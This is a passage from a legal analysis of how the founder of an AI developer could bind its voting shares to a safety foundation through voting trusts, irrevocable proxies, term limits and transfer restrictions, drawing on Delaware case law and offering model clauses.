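A founder and a foundation could make the same mistake without wanting secrecy. To strengthen their voting agreement, they might put the founder's shares in escrow and give the foundation's chair a fifteen-year proxy over all 60 million. That arrangement would have most of the elements in Abercrombie. A modern court might be more forgiving, because section 218(d) now protects irrevocable proxies that are not otherwise illegal, and the legislature has dropped the ten-year limit that shareholders once had reason to evade. But delivering a copy of the agreement and registering the shares is easy, and the coalition in Abercrombie lost its agreement because it did neither. If an outsider will control all the votes, the parties should follow section 218(a).

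In *Oceanic Exploration Co. v. Grynberg* (1981), the parties had labeled their contract a voting trust, but the company that wanted to enforce it argued that it was not one.

The Grynberg family owned 76% of Oceanic. By February 1976 the company was overdue on several large loans, and one lender, Morgan Guaranty Trust, had sued. The family agreed to put 51% of the stock into a four-year voting trust with three outside directors as trustees, and Morgan dropped its lawsuit and extended the loan. In June a second agreement enlarged the trust to the full 76% and lengthened it. It also gave Oceanic an option to buy the family's shares at $2.87 each, half the market price, with the option price rising 10% a year. Jack Grynberg had to resign as chairman. In October the family tried to revoke the trust and sued, alleging fraud.

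Brown held the June trust void for two technical reasons. The law then allowed shareholders to extend a voting trust only in its last two years, and this one had run for less than four months. The family had also pledged 4.4 million of the 5.2 million shares to creditors, so it could not transfer those shares to the trustees. One bank later released 1.9 million shares to the family, which kept them.

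The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Quillen, reversed and sent the case back without deciding who should win. Quillen asked whether the arrangement was close enough, in substance and purpose, to what the legislature had meant to regulate. The main purpose of the voting trust statute was to prevent secret groups of shareholders from taking control at other shareholders' expense. Oceanic said that it had been a party to the contract, had disclosed it to its shareholders and had needed it to avoid financial ruin. If Oceanic could prove this, the lower court could enforce the contract despite the technical defects.

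After Oceanic, a founder who accepts the benefits of a public deal will find it harder to get out of it because of a flaw in the paperwork, especially if the company has signed too. But the Grynbergs' technical objections kept the case going for years, and a foundation might not have the money to litigate for that long. A founder who has borrowed against the shares should get the lender's consent before transferring them.

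### Irrevocable proxies and the required interest

Unlike a voting trust, a proxy leaves the shares in the founder's name. The founder can normally cancel it at any time, and it expires after three years unless it specifies a longer period. Under section 212(e) of the Delaware Code, a proxy is irrevocable if it says so, but "only as long as" it is coupled with "an interest sufficient in law". The interest can be in the shares or in the company generally.

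The rule comes from the law of agency. An agent usually acts for the person who appointed them, and that person can dismiss them. But a lender may bargain for the right to vote the borrower's shares to protect its own money, and the borrower should not be able to cancel that right after receiving the loan.

The leading Delaware case arose from a quarrel between Herbert Haft, the founder and chief executive of Dart Group, and his son Ronald. In July 1993 Herbert sold Ronald his 57% of Dart's voting stock for $13.8 million, of which $2.8 million was in cash and the rest was a twenty-year note. Ronald gave his father a lifetime irrevocable proxy over the shares. By June 1995 they had fallen out, and Ronald declared the proxy revoked.

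Ronald lost because Allen (1995), in *Haft v. Haft*, found that Herbert had two interests. The first was a claim on the shares, which secured Ronald's note until he paid it. The second was Herbert's interest in keeping his job as Dart's chief executive, since a board that no longer needed his votes could dismiss him. Ronald argued that the proxy would at least become revocable once he paid, but Allen held that Herbert's interest in his job was enough to keep it irrevocable.

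He reached that result reluctantly. He thought a rule protecting a proxy "coupled only with the holder's interest in maintaining a salaried office" was mischievous, but the wording of the statute and two decisions from other states left him little choice. He worried that a person with votes but no share of the profits has poor incentives, and might refuse, unless paid, to elect a board that would accept the best investments. Even a lender with the votes would tend to avoid a risky but worthwhile project, because the shareholders would get most of the gain.

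A safety foundation would hold votes partly to turn down projects of that kind. Allen's argument therefore applies to it with some force, although he weighed costs to the company and its owners and did not discuss harm to outsiders. A supporter of the foundation would reply that shareholders also have poor incentives if a dangerous model would mostly hurt other people.

Lenders routinely use irrevocable proxies. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Guidance on Drafting Proxies* (2023) describes a loan agreement that let the lender vote the shares of the borrower's subsidiaries on any matter while a default continued. These proxies can work quickly. Ham's *Irrevocable Proxies in 2026* (2026) recounts how the lender Twin Brook used its proxies on December 21, 2022 to replace directors across a borrower's subsidiaries. The parent company filed for bankruptcy six days later and asked the court to undo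 the changes. The judge refused because the voting rights had already passed to the lender.

A foundation would like the same speed. If its proxy took effect when an outside evaluator found a breach of the mandate, the foundation could replace directors by written consent, where the charter allows this, and the founder would have to sue to challenge the change. The founder would probably ask for advance notice. Lenders resist giving notice, according to the law firm Goldberg Kohn, because a borrower could use the time to file for bankruptcy and block the proxy. A founder could similarly use a week's notice to put the disputed model on the market.

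### Would a safety body's proxy be irrevocable?

Suppose the founder gives the foundation a proxy labeled irrevocable, but the foundation owns no shares, has lent no money, and has no interest beyond keeping the company from causing a disaster. The proxy would almost certainly fail the test in section 212(e), because the law protects a proxy holder's own legal interest in the shares or the company, not an interest that anybody could have.

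The foundation's best argument would rely on the founder's promise. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law that Allen quoted, covers powers given "to secure the performance of a duty". A founder who has signed a voting agreement owes the foundation a duty to support its nominees, and the proxy secures that duty. But this argument is close to circular. If a promise about votes were itself a sufficient interest in those votes, every such promise could support an irrevocable proxy, and section 212(e) would exclude very little.

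The foundation could not rely on someone else's interest either, such as a donor's shares. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Determines When A Proxy Is Irrevocable* summarises a 2017 decision, *Zohar II 2005-1 Limited v. FSAR Holdings Inc.*, in which the court required the interest to belong to the person who receives the proxy. Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, explained in 2022 that courts also resolve any ambiguity about a grant of proxy authority in the shareholder's favour, because of the harm that can follow when votes and economic interests diverge.

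The foundation could try to acquire an interest, though some kinds are much stronger than others. One share would make it a part-owner, and section 212(e) sets no minimum. But Allen expressly left open whether Herbert Haft's 122,747 non-voting shares would have been enough. A court that doubts whether a chief executive's salary is a sufficient interest might well be reluctant to let one share support control of 60 million.

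It would be safer for the foundation to lend the founder $10 million for twenty years and take the 60 million shares as security. The foundation would then have an interest in the stock itself, which both Hafts agreed was sufficient to make a proxy irrevocable. That interest would last only as long as the debt, so the loan would have to forbid early repayment. Otherwise a wealthy founder could regain control of the votes by repaying the $10 million.

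Haft also suggests giving the proxy to the company's head of safety, whose job would supply the interest. But if the board dismissed the head of safety, the interest would disappear and the founder could revoke the proxy. This would give the board a reason to dismiss the head of safety just when the votes mattered most.

Section 218(a) does not require the trustee of a voting trust to have any interest, so a safety body with no financial stake should be a trustee rather than hold an irrevocable proxy. An irrevocable proxy suits a lender or investor who shares the safety body's aims and has money at risk.

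### Owners who gave up their votes under pressure

A founder who already controls a company loses power by signing a voting trust agreement or an irrevocable proxy, and gains nothing directly in return. In the best-known precedents, the owner signed because someone else controlled something the company needed.

Howard Hughes owned about 78% of Trans World Airlines (TWA) through his Hughes Tool Company. In 1960, when TWA needed money to pay for its new jets, a group of banks and insurance companies offered $165 million, but only if Hughes put his shares into a ten-year voting trust. He accepted at the end of December. The lenders chose two of the three trustees, former Ford chairman Ernest Breech and former US Steel chairman Irving Olds, and Hughes Tool chose the third, its own executive Raymond Holliday. Hughes kept the economic value of the shares, but the lenders' trustees could outvote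 his.

TWA soon had a new board and a new president, Charles Tillinghast. In June 1961 it sued Hughes and Hughes Tool, alleging that they had violated antitrust law through the way they controlled its aircraft supply. A court awarded TWA about $145 million, but the US Supreme Court overturned the judgment in 1973. Hughes never regained control of the airline and sold his shares in 1966 for about $546 million.

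The trust gave the lenders what they wanted, and Hughes did well financially, but the lawsuit would still worry an AI founder's lawyers. Once trustees choose the board, the company can sue its founder, and the trustees cannot simply order the directors to drop the case. A founder might therefore insist on choosing a minority of the trustees, or on limiting the trust to electing a few safety directors.

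The US government requires some foreign owners of defence contractors to give up control in a similar way. A company under foreign control cannot get or keep clearance for classified work unless it has dealt with the risk that its owner will interfere. The federal rule, 32 CFR 117.11, allows the owner to do this through a voting trust or a proxy agreement, which gives proxy holders the votes but not title to the shares.

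The owner normally proposes the trustees or proxy holders, but the government must approve them. They have to be American citizens who live in the United States, qualify for a security clearance and have no previous ties to the company or its owner. They join the board and run the company without consulting the owner. The owner keeps the profits and can reserve the right to approve a few major decisions, such as a merger, a sale of the company's assets or a bankruptcy filing.

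In exchange, the company can compete for classified contracts without restrictions based on its ownership. An owner who wants to keep some board seats can choose a weaker arrangement, called a special security agreement, but the company may need further approval to see the most secret information. The owner therefore has a commercial reason to give up more control.

The results are harder to judge than TWA's because much of the work is secret. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Defense Department could not be sure its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient. The report covered weaker arrangements as well as trusts and proxies. Its finding is a warning that a foundation needs someone to check what trustees do in office, even if it selects them carefully.

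### What could lead an AI founder to sign

Lenders' power to refuse financing has the clearest record of getting controlling shareholders to give up their votes. Hughes and the Grynbergs both did so when their companies needed money. Delaware's courts have long accepted voting trusts with this kind of purpose. *Delegation of Director's Principal Duties Insufficient to Invalidate a Voting Trust* (Rapp, 1957) discusses a trust meant to keep management stable during a refinancing. The plaintiffs objected that it let those in control stay there indefinitely, but the court upheld the trust because the plaintiffs had shown no fraud or abuse.

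AI developers also need a great deal of money, but a founder whose company can raise it from many sources can refuse any one lender's terms. Lenders choose trustees who will protect the loan. These trustees may oppose a release that could bankrupt the company but support one that endangers only outsiders. A safety body would need to contribute money itself or persuade a major lender to accept its trustees. It could also ask for a bond that carries votes, which section 221 of the Delaware Code allows a company's charter to provide.

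One nonprofit had even more power because it controlled a licence. In 1994 the Population Council, which works on family planning, obtained the rights to the abortion drug mifepristone from a French company. It chose Joseph Pike to bring the drug to market, and he set up a chain of companies that he controlled. When the Council learned in 1996 that he had pleaded guilty to forgery, it sued to remove him and threatened to cancel the sublicence on which the whole business depended.

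*Daniel v. Hawkins* (Valihura, 2023) describes the settlement that followed in early 1997. Pike agreed to sell 75 of his 100 shares in the controlling company and to give up the votes on all 100. The sale would take time, so he immediately gave three investors an irrevocable proxy. He kept the economic value of his other 25 shares and received half the payouts on the 75 he sold, up to $21.875 million. He also got a $3.5 million advance on those payouts and a five-year consulting contract worth $300,000 a year.

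The Council got Pike out and the project survived. The proxy was supposed to be temporary, but it was still in place more than two decades later, when investors went to court over whether it would bind a buyer of the shares.

This is the closest precedent for a safety organisation. The Council did not need to outvote Pike, because it controlled the sublicence, which he could not replace. It also let investors in the business hold the proxy. A safety body could likewise apply the pressure and let a sympathetic investor hold the proxy, although the investor might later put profit first. An equivalent to the sublicence would be hard to find. The suppliers AI developers most depend on sell chips and computing power, and they earn more when developers train and release more models.

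A government contract could also give a founder a reason to sign. The defence rule concerns foreign influence and does not require an American founder to give up votes for safety. But an agency that wanted an AI system for sensitive work could write a similar condition into the contract, or Congress could create a new rule. The government would have to choose the trustees carefully, because an agency eager to use the most powerful models might appoint people who would speed up their release.

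A founder might also sign to settle a lawsuit or an investigation, as Pike did. This pressure can disappear quickly, so the other side will want the votes transferred at once. But haste also makes it more likely that the signer will challenge the agreement later. The Grynbergs claimed that they had been given only 24 hours to accept the June agreement and that the company had misled them about the reason. A foundation that expects its trust to survive if the founder has second thoughts should make sure that the founder has independent lawyers and enough time to read the documents.

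In all these cases the owner gave up votes and kept most of the money. An AI founder could ask for the same terms, and also that any merger require the founder's consent, a right that foreign owners of defence contractors can reserve. The foundation can safely grant this right if a merger also needs the trustee's approval.

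## How long a voting commitment can last

Delaware now lets a voting trust or voting agreement run for as long as the parties choose. For much of the twentieth century the limit was ten years, and several other jurisdictions still apply that limit to voting trusts. The term matters because a founder who comes to dislike a safety mandate may only have to wait for the trust or agreement to expire.

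Suppose the founder in the example signs a ten-year voting trust on December 1, 2026, and transfers the 60 million shares that day. The founder gets the votes back on December 1, 2036, regardless of what the company is building then.

### The ten-year cap in Delaware

The Delaware General Assembly rewrote the state's voting trust law in April 1935 with *An Act to Amend Chapter 65 of the Revised Code of Delaware*. Shareholders could give a trustee their votes "for any period of time determined by such agreement, not exceeding ten years". They could extend the trust by up to ten more years, but only during its last year and only if the trustees consented in writing. The trustees also had to file the extension at the company's Delaware office before the old term ran out. An extension bound only the people who signed it.

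Under those rules, the founder and the trustee could not have extended the 2026 trust before December 2035, so the foundation would have spent nine years not knowing whether the founder would renew.

Delaware's courts enforced the ten-year cap harshly. In the Court of Chancery's *Perry v. Missouri-Kansas Pipe Line Co* (1937), shareholders had put shares into a trust that ran for eleven years, from April 1930 to April 1941. A defendant argued that 1941 was a slip for 1940, since the trust certificates promised the shares back from April 1940. He also argued that the court should cut the term to ten years. The judge rejected both arguments and held the whole trust void, although it was only seven years old. He reasoned that courts had long disliked voting trusts, so he saw no reason to read the statute generously.

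Extensions also failed because of their timing. Five shareholders of Belle Isle Corporation formed a voting trust in January 1929, and it came to hold about 77% of the stock. In December 1938, a few weeks before it expired, they extended it to January 1944. A further attempt to extend it came in May 1939, more than four years before the new expiry date. Seitz heard the challenge to that attempt, and the court struck the arrangement down in 1946 for breaking the extension rules.

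Delaware passed a major revision of its corporation law on July 3, 1967, according to Widener Law's *Delaware General Corporation Law Revision Committee Documents*. Under the revised section 218, the ten-year limit covered voting agreements as well as trusts. By the time of the Grynbergs' dispute, shareholders could extend a trust during its last two years, rather than only in its last year.

Section 218(a) of today's Delaware Code keeps the 1935 phrase only up to "determined by such agreement", dropping its last four words and the rules on extensions. The change almost certainly dates from 1994. The amendment history in the Delaware Code's *Voting trusts and other voting agreements* (2021) lists six sections of chapter 263 in volume 69 of the session laws, more than for any other act. The next chapter in that volume, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 1, Title 8, Section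 151, Delaware Code* (1994), became law on June 27, 1994, and took effect on July 1.

### Why legislatures capped the term, and why some stopped

Many early judges thought that votes should stay with the company's owners, and some held every voting trust void for that reason. The plaintiff in Perry still made this complaint in 1937, saying the trust stopped the company's "real owners" from managing it. By then the legislature had settled the question with a compromise that let shareholders separate votes from ownership, but only for a limited time. Property law similarly stopped people from tying up their assets for generations, and the judge in Perry drew on that tradition when he refused to save the trust.

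The cap also obstructed arrangements that few people would call abusive. Before 1997 Maryland allowed one extra term of up to ten years, but under conditions so narrow that they look written for a particular family or foundation. According to the Laws of Maryland's *Session Laws, 1997* (1997), another trust had to have already held at least half of the stock for at least ten years. Most of that trust's income also had to go to charities or schools that did much of their work in Maryland. The state then repealed the limit and the exception together, as the Maryland General Assembly's *Corporations and Real Estate Investment Trusts* (1997) records.

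The most likely reason for repeal is that the cap restricted careless drafters more reliably than people trying to entrench themselves. Shareholders who wanted permanent control could put their stock in a holding company or use the charter to create a class of shares with special voting rights, and neither needed an end date. The ten-year limit therefore mainly affected people who had chosen the arrangement they had to disclose to other shareholders. The argument for keeping a cap is that circumstances change, and without one, a trustee with no money at stake could control a company long after everyone who agreed to the trust has left.

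### The rules by state

The law of the state where a company is incorporated determines how long a voting trust or voting agreement can last. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas and the other developers described earlier are incorporated in Delaware, and neither state sets a maximum duration. That could change for a company that reincorporated in another state.

In the table, Delaware's entries follow its 2026 code, the District of Columbia's voting trust entry follows a 2024 copy of its code, and Maryland's reflects the 1997 repeal. The remaining entries describe the law as of around 2024. A founder's lawyers should check them before anyone signs, since states often amend these statutes. The Model Business Corporation Act is a template that many states copy in whole or in part, and it has no legal force itself.

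| Law | Voting agreement | Voting trust | Extending a voting trust | Proxy that states no term | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | No maximum | No maximum | Written amendment at any time, with a copy to the company | 3 years | Title 8, §§ 212, 218 |
| Nevada | 15 years, renewable in the last 2 | 15 years | In the last 2 years, for up to 15 more | 6 months | NRS 78.355, 78.365 |
| Texas | No maximum | No maximum | As the agreement provides | 11 months | Business Organizations Code §§ 6.251, 6.252, 21.368 |
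| California | No maximum | 10 years | In the last 2 years, for up to 10 more | 11 months | Corporations Code §§ 705, 706 |
| New York | No maximum | 10 years | In the last 6 months, for up to 10 more | 11 months | Business Corporation Law §§ 609, 620, 621 |
| Maryland | No maximum | No maximum since 1997 | As the agreement provides | 11 months | Corporations and Associations §§ 2-507, 2-510 |
| District of Columbia | No maximum | 10 years | At any time, for up to 10 years from the first signature | 11 months | § 29-305.40 (voting trusts) |
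| Model Act | No maximum | No maximum | As the agreement provides | 11 months | §§ 7.22, 7.30, 7.31 |

In the District of Columbia, extending a voting trust early forfeits the rest of its current term, because the new term starts when the first shareholder signs the extension. A 2026 trust extended in 2030 would end in 2040, not 2046. The Code of the District of Columbia's *Voting trusts* also contains a drafting error. It provides that a trust "shall not be valid for not more than 10 years", which read literally would forbid short trusts, but the reference to extensions makes clear that the drafters meant a cap.

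Nevada's law is more lenient than Delaware's was in 1937. It shortens a thirty-year agreement to fifteen years and leaves its other terms in force.

### Proxies can end in two ways

An irrevocable proxy in Delaware can end when its term runs out (three years by default) or when the holder loses the required interest.

Suppose the foundation makes its twenty-year loan to the founder and takes the proxy on December 1, 2026. If the document calls the proxy irrevocable but states no term, the founder can argue that it expired after three years, on December 1, 2029, with seventeen years left on the loan. If the document states a thirty-year term, the founder can still revoke the proxy once the loan is repaid. The foundation should therefore state a term at least as long as the loan. Herbert Haft avoided the three-year limit by taking a proxy for life.

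A voting agreement that relies on a proxy for enforcement has the same weakness. The promise to vote for safety directors may last thirty years, but if the attached proxy has no stated term, it could lapse after three years, and the foundation would again have to sue over each vote.

Nevada is stricter about proxies that give no interest to the holder. Their stated term cannot exceed seven years.

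### Purpose trusts and charter provisions

A Delaware purpose trust can hold shares forever. The rule against perpetuities traditionally limited how long an owner could tie up property, but the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 5, of Title 25* abolished it for personal property held in trust, which includes shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust therefore faces no deadline under this rule, though a trust's own terms can provide for its end.

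The trust is only as useful as the votes attached to its shares, which depend on the charter. A Delaware company exists forever unless its charter sets an end date. This rule was already in the 1935 act. A charter provision lasts until the company ends or the board and the shareholders amend it.

In the example, the word "safely" stays in the company's stated purpose because the trustee casts 60 million votes against removing it. The charter provision has no expiry date, but the trust that protects it ends in 2036. The votes then return to the founder, and a friendly board can propose deleting the word the next day.

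A special class of shares avoids this problem. By 1935, a Delaware statute required an amendment that harms one class's special rights to win that class's approval as well as the general vote, and the principle remains in Delaware law. If the foundation held a separate class with the right to elect three directors, it could block an amendment removing that right, even after the founder's own promise had ended. Creating the class requires a charter amendment, so the founder would need the board's help.

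### Choosing how the commitment ends

A fixed term is the easiest for a founder to accept, because the founder can see in advance what the promise involves giving up. But the founder also knows how long to hold out. Suppose an outside test finds a serious fault in a new model in October 2036, and the three safety directors persuade the board to delay the release. The founder can wait until December 1, when the term ends, take back the votes and, if the charter allows written consents, remove the three directors the same day.

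The parties can soften this deadline by agreeing that the trust continues while a required test or a claim of breach is unresolved. They can also stagger the board, so that a third of the directors are elected each year to three-year terms. If the safety directors were elected in the spring of 2036, they would serve until 2039, and under Delaware's default rule shareholders could not remove them early without cause.

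A renewable term helps only if the founder cannot veto the renewal. If the founder has to sign again, as New York requires for a voting trust, the foundation can count on only ten years. Delaware now allows a trust that renews every five years unless the founder and the foundation both agree to end it. A founder would see little difference between that and a permanent transfer, and might demand more in return.

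An ending event ties the commitment to the problem it is meant to solve. As Brown described it, the Grynbergs' four-year trust would end early if an oil field produced for 15 days in a row. The family was giving up its votes until the company had recovered, and steady production was a sign of recovery that anyone could check.

An AI developer has no equally good signal for ending the trust. The parties might choose the date when a federal licensing law for advanced models takes effect, which is easy to observe, but Congress could pass a weak law. An event such as "advanced AI is safe" describes the real aim, but the parties would argue about whether it had happened, as Anthropic's trouble deciding whether its models had crossed its own danger thresholds suggests. The founder must also be unable to cause the event, for example by moving the relevant models to a sister company.

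An independent body could decide whether the event has happened. The Delaware General Assembly made clear in 1994 that the terms of special shares in a charter may also depend on "the occurrence of any event", including a decision by any person or body. A charter could therefore end the foundation's class of shares when a named regulator certifies that a licensing system is working.

Leaving out an end date is risky, even though it seems to make a commitment strongest. Section 218(a) refers to a period "determined by" the agreement and lets the trustee vote during the period the agreement specifies, so the founder could argue that a trust with no stated period does not meet the statute. For a voting agreement, the risk is that courts sometimes let either side end a contract of indefinite length after reasonable notice. The parties should write "until the Company dissolves" or set a term of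 ninety-nine years.

### Expiring too soon or lasting too long

At the pace Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy so far, a policy copied into a ten-year mandate in December 2026 would be about 26 versions behind when the mandate expired. A detailed mandate could force the company to spend months on tests that no longer measure anything useful, or forbid a training method that had turned out to be safer, and a founder bound by it could reasonably object.

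The opposite risk is that the mandate expires just as the company builds the models it was written for. Nobody can say in 2026 when that will be, so any fixed expiry date is partly a guess. The founder would also have the strongest reasons to refuse a renewal then, because the most powerful models would probably be the most valuable.

A term that is too long is easier to correct than one that is too short. While a trust is running, the parties can amend it in writing whenever they agree. Once it has expired, the foundation has nothing to bargain with, and only the founder can decide to set up another. This favours a long term for the voting commitment, with a quicker way to update the technical requirements.

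One weakness in the argument is that the foundation has to agree to the updates. Its trustees may be attached to ideas they formed in 2026, or they may withhold consent to win some other concession. Over thirty years the foundation could also run out of money or change its aims. The agreement should therefore let an outside reviewer replace an obsolete test even if the foundation objects, and name a successor in case the foundation closes.

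A term clause built on these choices might read:

> 5. This trust begins on December 1, 2026, and ends on December 1, 2056.
>
> 6. It ends earlier if the Reviewer certifies that a federal licensing law covers all the models described in Schedule A and requires testing at least as strict.
>
> 7. If a required test or a claim of breach is unresolved on the end date, the trust continues until 180 days after the Arbitrator closes the matter.
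>
> 8. The Reviewer will examine Schedule A every two years and may replace any test that no longer measures its intended risk. The Reviewer may not remove a commitment.

Clause 8 separates the commitments, which should change rarely, from the methods of checking them. It gives the reviewer considerable power, so the founder will want a say in choosing the reviewer. The founder may also refuse to give up the votes for thirty years, particularly if no lender or supplier is pressing for that term. In that case, a ten-year trust with clause 7 and a staggered board would be a sensible fallback. The foundation could use the ten years to seek a permanent class of shares.

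## What happens when shares are sold, diluted or merged away

A voting agreement binds the people who signed it, and a buyer normally gets the votes along with the stock. A thirty-year agreement can therefore lose its effect in its second year if the founder sells the shares. The founder can also lose control without selling if the company issues new shares or merges with another company. The clauses below extend the model agreement between the founder and the foundation to cover these events.

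### Transfer restrictions that bind a buyer

Suppose the founder sells all 60 million shares to a private investor. Clause 1 covers the shares the founder "then holds", so after the sale it covers none. The founder has not breached the agreement, and the investor now has 60% of the votes without being bound by it.

A transfer restriction can prevent this by forbidding a sale unless the buyer first signs the voting agreement. Section 202 of the Delaware Code, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2026, allows such restrictions in the charter, in the bylaws or in an agreement among shareholders, whether or not the company is a party. The restriction must be in writing and appear conspicuously on the share certificate or, if the shares have no certificate, in the notice the company sends to their holder. It then binds anyone who later acquires the shares. Without a conspicuous notation or notice,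 it binds only a person who actually knows about it.

According to Justia's summary of *Henry v. Phixios Holdings, Inc*, a 2017 Chancery decision, an unmarked restriction binds a buyer only if he knew of it before acquiring the stock, or later votes for it or agrees to it. The law firm Chapman reports the court's reasoning that a company could otherwise sell stock to an investor who expected to resell it freely, while hiding a restriction that reduced its value. The foundation should therefore see the notice before it relies on the restriction.

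Section 202 also permits a restriction that gives the company, or the holders of any class of its securities, the power to approve a buyer. A right of approval for the foundation alone does not fit this description, because its one ordinary share does not make it the holder of a class. The section also permits a ban on transfers to a designated class of people, such as everyone who has not signed the agreement, if the designation is not "manifestly unreasonable". The foundation could also take a right to buy the shares before anyone else. It could hardly afford 60 million shares in an AI developer, but the agreement could let it pass the right to a sympathetic investor.

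The final item covers any other lawful restriction, so a clause that fits none of the listed kinds may still be valid. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 202* adds that a restriction must be reasonable, and that a buyer who takes shares in violation of it gets no title to them. A duty to find a buyer who will sign is much easier to defend as reasonable than a thirty-year ban on selling. The founder would find it even harder to object if a future government licence required the voting arrangement, because section 202 conclusively presumes that complying with a regulatory requirement is a reasonable purpose.

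A new restriction binds shares already issued only if their holders agree to it or vote for it. Each co-founder whose votes matter therefore has to sign.

> 9. The Founder will not transfer any Share unless the new holder first signs this Agreement and accepts all the Founder's duties. This applies to sales, gifts and inheritance, and to every later transfer. The Company will put this restriction on the certificates, or in the notice for shares without certificates.

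The company needs to sign clause 9 as well, since the founder cannot make it send notices.

### Daniel v. Hawkins and the buyer who never signed

Clause 9 depends on each buyer signing. An irrevocable proxy could in theory bind a buyer who refuses to sign, but the Delaware Supreme Court made this difficult in 2023. That case concerned a proxy that Joseph Pike granted when the Population Council forced him out of the mifepristone business.

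Three investors, Bradley Daniel, Brian Freeman and Jeff Rush, held the proxy over all 100 shares of the company at the top of the business. The 75 shares that Pike sold ended up in a partnership in which Sharon Hawkins owned 88%. Freeman resigned in 1999, writing that the role was no longer necessary once the refinancing and restructuring were over. Daniel stayed on, and according to Valihura, he has collected about $10.3 million in fees as a proxy holder.

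The partnership dissolved in February 2021 and had to sell its shares. Hawkins's husband suggested a price of $12 million to $15 million if the shares came free of the proxy. Rush assumed that the proxy would stay and made an offer that valued the whole partnership at about $6 million. Both men had an interest in the outcome, so the gap is only a rough guide to what the votes were worth.

Daniel argued that the proxy would bind any buyer of the shares. Under its terms, it "shall not be terminated by any act of the Stockholder" or by "any other event", apart from a few listed exceptions, and he considered a sale to be such an act. The proxy also bound the parties' "permitted assigns", which he took to include a buyer.

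The court disagreed. The document defined the "Stockholder" as Pike and covered only the shares the Stockholder held at the time of each vote. An addendum bound the first buyer by name, which would have been unnecessary if the proxy followed the shares automatically. The addendum also required that buyer to bind any of its affiliates that received the shares, but did not mention outsiders. The termination clause could mean only that an owner could not cancel the proxy while still owning the shares, and "permitted assigns" could mean people who took over the proxy holders' rights.

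Delaware courts read an ambiguous proxy in the shareholder's favour, so Daniel needed wording that plainly bound later owners, and he didn't have it. Valihura therefore did not have to show that Daniel's reading was impossible. Daniel also could not use outside evidence of what the parties had intended to make up for the missing wording.

Clause 1 of the model agreement has the same weakness, because "then holds" also ties the promise to one owner. In an earlier case, *Genger*, a proxy over shares "now or hereafter owned by the Trust" ended when the trust sold them. The Court of Chancery observed that the holder could easily have added "this Proxy shall bind any subsequent transferees". In *Daniel*, the lower court thought a buyer must also know about the proxy to be bound by it. The Supreme Court did not need to decide this, but a foundation should assume the lower court was right and note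 the proxy on the share certificates.

> 10. The Proxy binds every later holder of the Shares, however that holder acquires them, and will appear on the certificates or in the notice for shares without certificates.

The foundation would still need an interest under section 212(e), so if it relies on a loan to the founder, the shares must still secure that loan after the sale.

A voting trust avoids most of this trouble, because the votes stay with the trustee. A founder can sell only the economic benefit and the right to receive the shares when the trust ends.

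### Gifts, inheritance and pledged shares

Founders often give stock to charity, as Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to do. A charity that receives 20 million shares without signing anything can vote them as it likes and may well want to sell them.

Clause 9 covers gifts, and section 202 expressly extends a properly noted restriction to executors, administrators, trustees and guardians. An executor may need to raise money quickly to pay taxes, so the agreement should allow a prompt sale to any buyer who signs. If it lets the foundation veto individual buyers, the estate will have a sympathetic case for having a court set the restriction aside.

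Borrowing creates a slower risk. A founder who wants cash without selling can pledge shares to a bank. Under section 217 of the Delaware Code, the founder continues to vote the pledged shares unless the transfer on the company's books expressly gives the lender that power. But if the founder defaults, the bank can sell the shares to the highest bidder, who could easily be unaware of any restriction on them. According to the official comment to D.C. Code *§ 28:8-204*, the District of Columbia's version of a uniform commercial rule, a restriction that isn't noted on the share certificate has no effect against a person who doesn't know about it.

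Putting the restriction on the certificate solves the problem with bidders, but it may not work against a bank that took its security before the restriction existed, since the bank can argue that its right came first. The safest solution is to get the bank's signature. The Grynbergs' voting trust ran into trouble partly because the family had already pledged most of its stock.

> 11. The Founder may pledge Shares only to a lender that has signed this Agreement. After a default, the lender will first offer the Shares to the Foundation or its nominee, and will otherwise sell only to a buyer who signs this Agreement.

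This will make borrowing more expensive because fewer people will bid for shares with committed votes. The two valuations in *Daniel* suggest that the discount on such shares could be large.

### How a founder loses the majority

Even a perfect transfer restriction cannot keep the founder's votes above half. Suppose the founder has 130 million ten-vote shares and everybody else has 870 million one-vote shares. The founder owns 13% of the equity and casts 1,300 million of the 2,170 million votes, or 59.9%.

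The founder then sells 60 million shares on the stock market. Under a common charter term, each share carries only one vote once sold, so their 600 million votes become 60 million. The founder is left with 700 million votes out of 1,630 million, or 42.9%. Clause 9 could not have prevented this, because buyers on a stock exchange don't sign voting agreements. Even if they all did, they and the founder would together have only 46.6% of the votes.

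If the founder sells nothing and the company issues 500 million one-vote shares, the founder still has 1,300 million votes, but they are now 48.7% of a total of 2,670 million. The last column of the table shows how many of the other shareholders' votes it would take to pass a charter amendment that the founder opposes.

| Event | Founder's votes | Other votes | Founder's share | Other votes needed to amend the charter |
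|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1,300 million | 870 million | 59.9% | Impossible |
| Founder sells 60 million shares | 700 million | 930 million | 42.9% | More than 87.6% |
| Company issues 500 million shares | 1,300 million | 1,370 million | 48.7% | More than 97.4% |
| Both | 700 million | 1,430 million | 32.9% | More than 74.5% |

The agreement still binds the founder in every row. But suppose that after the sale the founder casts 700 million votes for the three safety directors, as promised, and investors cast 750 million for their rivals. The safety directors lose, and because the founder has not broken the agreement, the foundation has nobody to sue.

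A shareholder with a large minority of the votes can still win many votes, particularly when it only has to block a proposal. An amendment needs a majority of all outstanding votes, so every shareholder who doesn't vote helps the founder block it. After the share issue alone, almost all the other shareholders would have to vote, and nearly unanimously, to remove the word "safely" from the charter. Elections are easier for them because the candidates with the most votes win. If the founder has sold shares and the company has issued new ones, 49% of the other shareholders' votes are enough to beat the founder's candidates.

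The founder loses the majority after selling a little over 39 million shares, or after the company issues 430 million new ones. The agreement can set a floor above that point.

> 12. The Founder will not sell or convert Shares if this would leave the Founder with less than 55% of the votes. The Founder will vote against any charter amendment that authorises new voting shares which could have the same effect.

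With this floor, the founder could sell about 21 million shares. The second sentence is weaker than it looks, because the directors can normally issue shares that the charter already authorises without asking shareholders to change it. The foundation should check how many authorised shares remain unissued before it signs, or ask the company to promise not to issue them.

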